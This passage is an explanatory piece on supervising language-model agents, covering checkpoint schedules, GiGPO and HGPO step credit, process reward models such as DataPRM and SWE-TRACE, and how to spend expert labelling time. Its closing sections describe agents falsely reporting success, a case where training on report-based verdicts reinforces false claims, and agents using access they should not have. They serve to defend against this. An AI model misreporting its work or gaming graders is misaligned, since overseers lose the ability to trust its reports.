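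If some of the agent's steps blur the evidence more than others, the best schedule puts each checkpoint as late as the available evidence allows. *The Critical Horizon* works this out for a customer's 50 contacts with a company, where $\eta$ is 0.6 for the early contacts and 0.95 for the later ones. The best place for a single checkpoint is after contact 16, rather than halfway through. A reviewer who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time loses only about as much evidence as three extra steps at $\eta = 0.85$.

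These schedules treat all errors as equally serious, but an expert usually knows that some are worse than others. A review just before the agent sends a payment or deletes a file can prevent harm as well as provide a label. It also helps to review the work when it is easy to inspect, such as when a program is ready to run.

### Credit for single turns

Training methods can also extract more information from the final score by comparing runs that pass through the same environment state. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation), which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for language-model agents. It first compares whole runs, as GRPO does, then finds states that occur in several runs and compares the agent's actions in them.

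Suppose four runs of a shopping task reach the same results page. Two filter by size and both succeed, while two go to the next page and only one succeeds. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GiGPO calculates a step credit for each click by subtracting the average from the run's score and dividing by the standard deviation. Ignoring discounting for later rewards, each filter click gets 0.58, and the next-page clicks get 0.58 and −1.73, or −0.58 on average. GiGPO adds this step credit to the credit for the whole run. It needs no extra runs or value network, and it raised success rates over GRPO by more than 12 points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by more than 9 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

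The method depends on states repeating exactly, because a state that occurs only once gets no step credit. Exact repeats are common in a small text-based shop but rare on a real desktop, where a clock or a notification can make every screen unique. Two runs can also reach the same page with different histories, for example if only one of them has checked the user's size. A successor, HGPO (hierarchy-of-groups policy optimisation, 2026), therefore compares each step within several groups, which differ in how much recent history their steps share, and gives more weight to the groups that share more.

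Comparing runs from a shared state removes the effect of earlier luck, but later luck still affects the final scores. If the page appears 200 steps before the end, the two clicks may still have almost the same success rate. AdaStep addresses later luck more directly by reducing a step's credit when later events explain the result. None of these methods can find a difference that doesn't show up in the final scores, which is the reason to look for evidence in the middle of the run.

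### Models that inspect the work as it happens

A process reward model can supply that evidence more cheaply than an expert, but models trained on mathematics don't transfer well to agents. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on data analysis tasks. One, ThinkPRM, raised accuracy from 32.67% to 40.00% by choosing among 16 attempts, but none did better than a simple majority vote.

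The models missed silent errors, where code runs without an error message but produces the wrong result. They also penalized useful exploration. For example, an agent that requests a column called "dataset" and gets an error message has learned something about the file and can correct itself on the next step.

Qiu and colleagues' own model, DataPRM, can run code to inspect the agent's files before it scores a step. It uses three grades to distinguish correctable errors made while exploring from irrecoverable ones. DataPRM has 4 billion parameters and learned from just over 7,000 labelled examples. Using it to choose among several attempts improved results by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep, and it beat a model with 235 billion parameters that judged its own work. Agents trained with its step scores reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, ahead of agents trained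 on outcomes alone.

SWE-TRACE applies step scores to coding agents. During training, a separate model scores intermediate steps against a rubric, a written list of criteria, to supplement the final test result. The same scoring later helps the agent drop weak actions before carrying them out, which takes less computation than completing many runs and choosing the best.

For its demonstrations, SWE-TRACE scores each possible action $a$ after history $h_t$ by a formula:

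$$S(h_t,a) = \lambda_1\Delta_{\text{test}} + \lambda_2\Delta_{\text{scope}} + \lambda_3\Delta_{\text{patch}} + \lambda_4\Delta_{\text{info}} - \lambda_5 C_{\text{tok}} - \lambda_6 C_{\text{red}}$$

The formula rewards an action for making more tests pass, moving towards the faulty code, bringing the edit closer to the known repair, or revealing useful information. It penalizes length and repetition, and the weights $\lambda$ set the balance between these terms. Unlike a verdict, the formula can reward a good search before anything has been fixed.

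This method works only because Han and colleagues planted the bugs themselves and so know where they are. They created about 140,000 candidate bugs in 77 code repositories and kept 60,000. In a comparison on 25 repositories, showing the bug-writing model the relevant tests raised the share of usable bugs from 35.0% to 50.7%. The resulting system improved models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. In real work, nobody knows the repair in advance, and scoring closeness to one known repair could also penalise a different repair that is just as good.

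### How to spend 200 hours of an expert's time

The best kind of label depends on the task. In an invented example, an expert has 200 hours to label 100-step episodes and can spend them in three ways.

| Label | Time per episode | Episodes labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Final score or verdict | 10 minutes | 1,200 |
| Three checkpoints and a final review | 40 minutes | 300 |
| First-error label | 2 hours | 100 |

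The two hours for a first-error label follow the pace of the Who&When annotators, and the other times are assumptions.

Suppose first that the score is a sum of step rewards, as when an agent files 100 separate documents. Each step offers two actions, the agent has tried both at random, and the random errors in the step rewards are independent. Least squares on the total scores of 1,200 episodes estimates the effect of each choice with an error of about 0.6 times the random error in one step's reward. Using 300 episodes with a subtotal for every 25 steps gives the same accuracy. Because subtotals require only a quarter as many episodes, they are the better choice when episodes are expensive to run, while final scores are better when episodes are cheap. Labels that mark only the first error do badly here because they contain no reward amounts and no information about later steps.

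Under an all-success rule, the best way to supervise depends on how good the agent already is. The next table shows the total information, in bits, that the labels give about where the episodes first went wrong, assuming that the expert makes no mistakes and errors are independent.

| Each step is right | Episodes that pass | Verdicts | Checkpoints | First-error labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.6% | 63 bits | 350 bits | 570 bits |
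| 99.5% of the time | 61% | 1,160 bits | 530 bits | 360 bits |

First-error labels are the best use of an expert's time for the weaker agent, whose 1,200 verdicts include only about seven passes. This is still true if experts name the right step only 63% of the time and get each review or verdict right 90% of the time, which lowers the first row to about 18, 190 and 290 bits. For the stronger agent, verdicts are much better, because they are quick and each one provides nearly a full bit.

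Poor coverage changes the problem, because labels can only apply to actions the agent has tried. Suppose only one action works at step 30, and the agent picks it once in 1,000 runs. The 1,200 verdicts would include that action about once, and the smaller sets would probably miss it.

The expert does better here by combining first-error labels with verdicts. Ten first-error labels take 20 hours and show that step 30 is the problem. The expert can spend the remaining 180 hours giving 1,080 verdicts on runs that restart just before step 30 and try a different action. With 20 alternatives, each gets 54 runs, enough to distinguish an action that succeeds half the time from one that almost never does. If the environment can't restart, the expert may have to demonstrate the right action instead.

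### What the expert should look at

An expert who reads only the agent's final report judges the report, not the work behind it. Qiu and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to draw a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around proposed roads on a map of deforestation. The agent said it would draw the zone in light coral, the code ran, and a message confirmed the file was saved, but the zone wasn't on the map. A process reward model marked the step correct, and an expert who read the text without opening the image could easily have made the same mistake.

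Training on such verdicts can teach an agent to make false claims. Suppose every attempt at a hard task fails, and half of the agent's reports admit the failure while the other half claim success. An expert who relies on the reports might pass 60% of the false ones and none of the honest ones. The average pass rate is 30%, so GRPO reinforces the false reports and discourages the honest ones, even though all the attempts failed.

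The expert should therefore start with the original request and what the agent produced, and test the result before reading the agent's account. This could mean running a program on cases the agent didn't choose, or checking the restaurant's record of an order. The expert also needs the log of actions and what the agent saw after each one to judge how it did the work, since it may have reached a correct result through a lucky guess or by using access it shouldn't have used.

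Checkpoint reviews need the same care, because an agent's summary of its progress can be as wrong as its final report. Checking each step on its own isn't enough either. When *The Critical Horizon* applied an automatic arithmetic check to 50 solutions, eight had a wrong final answer even though at least 80% of their steps passed, and six of those passed on every step. The check couldn't detect mistakes in setting up the problem or reading off the answer. A reviewer should therefore check whether the agent is still working on the task the user set, as well as whether its latest steps are correct.

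After checking the work, the expert can compare it with the agent's report and score the report's accuracy separately. An agent that admits a failure can then receive a higher reward than one that hides it.
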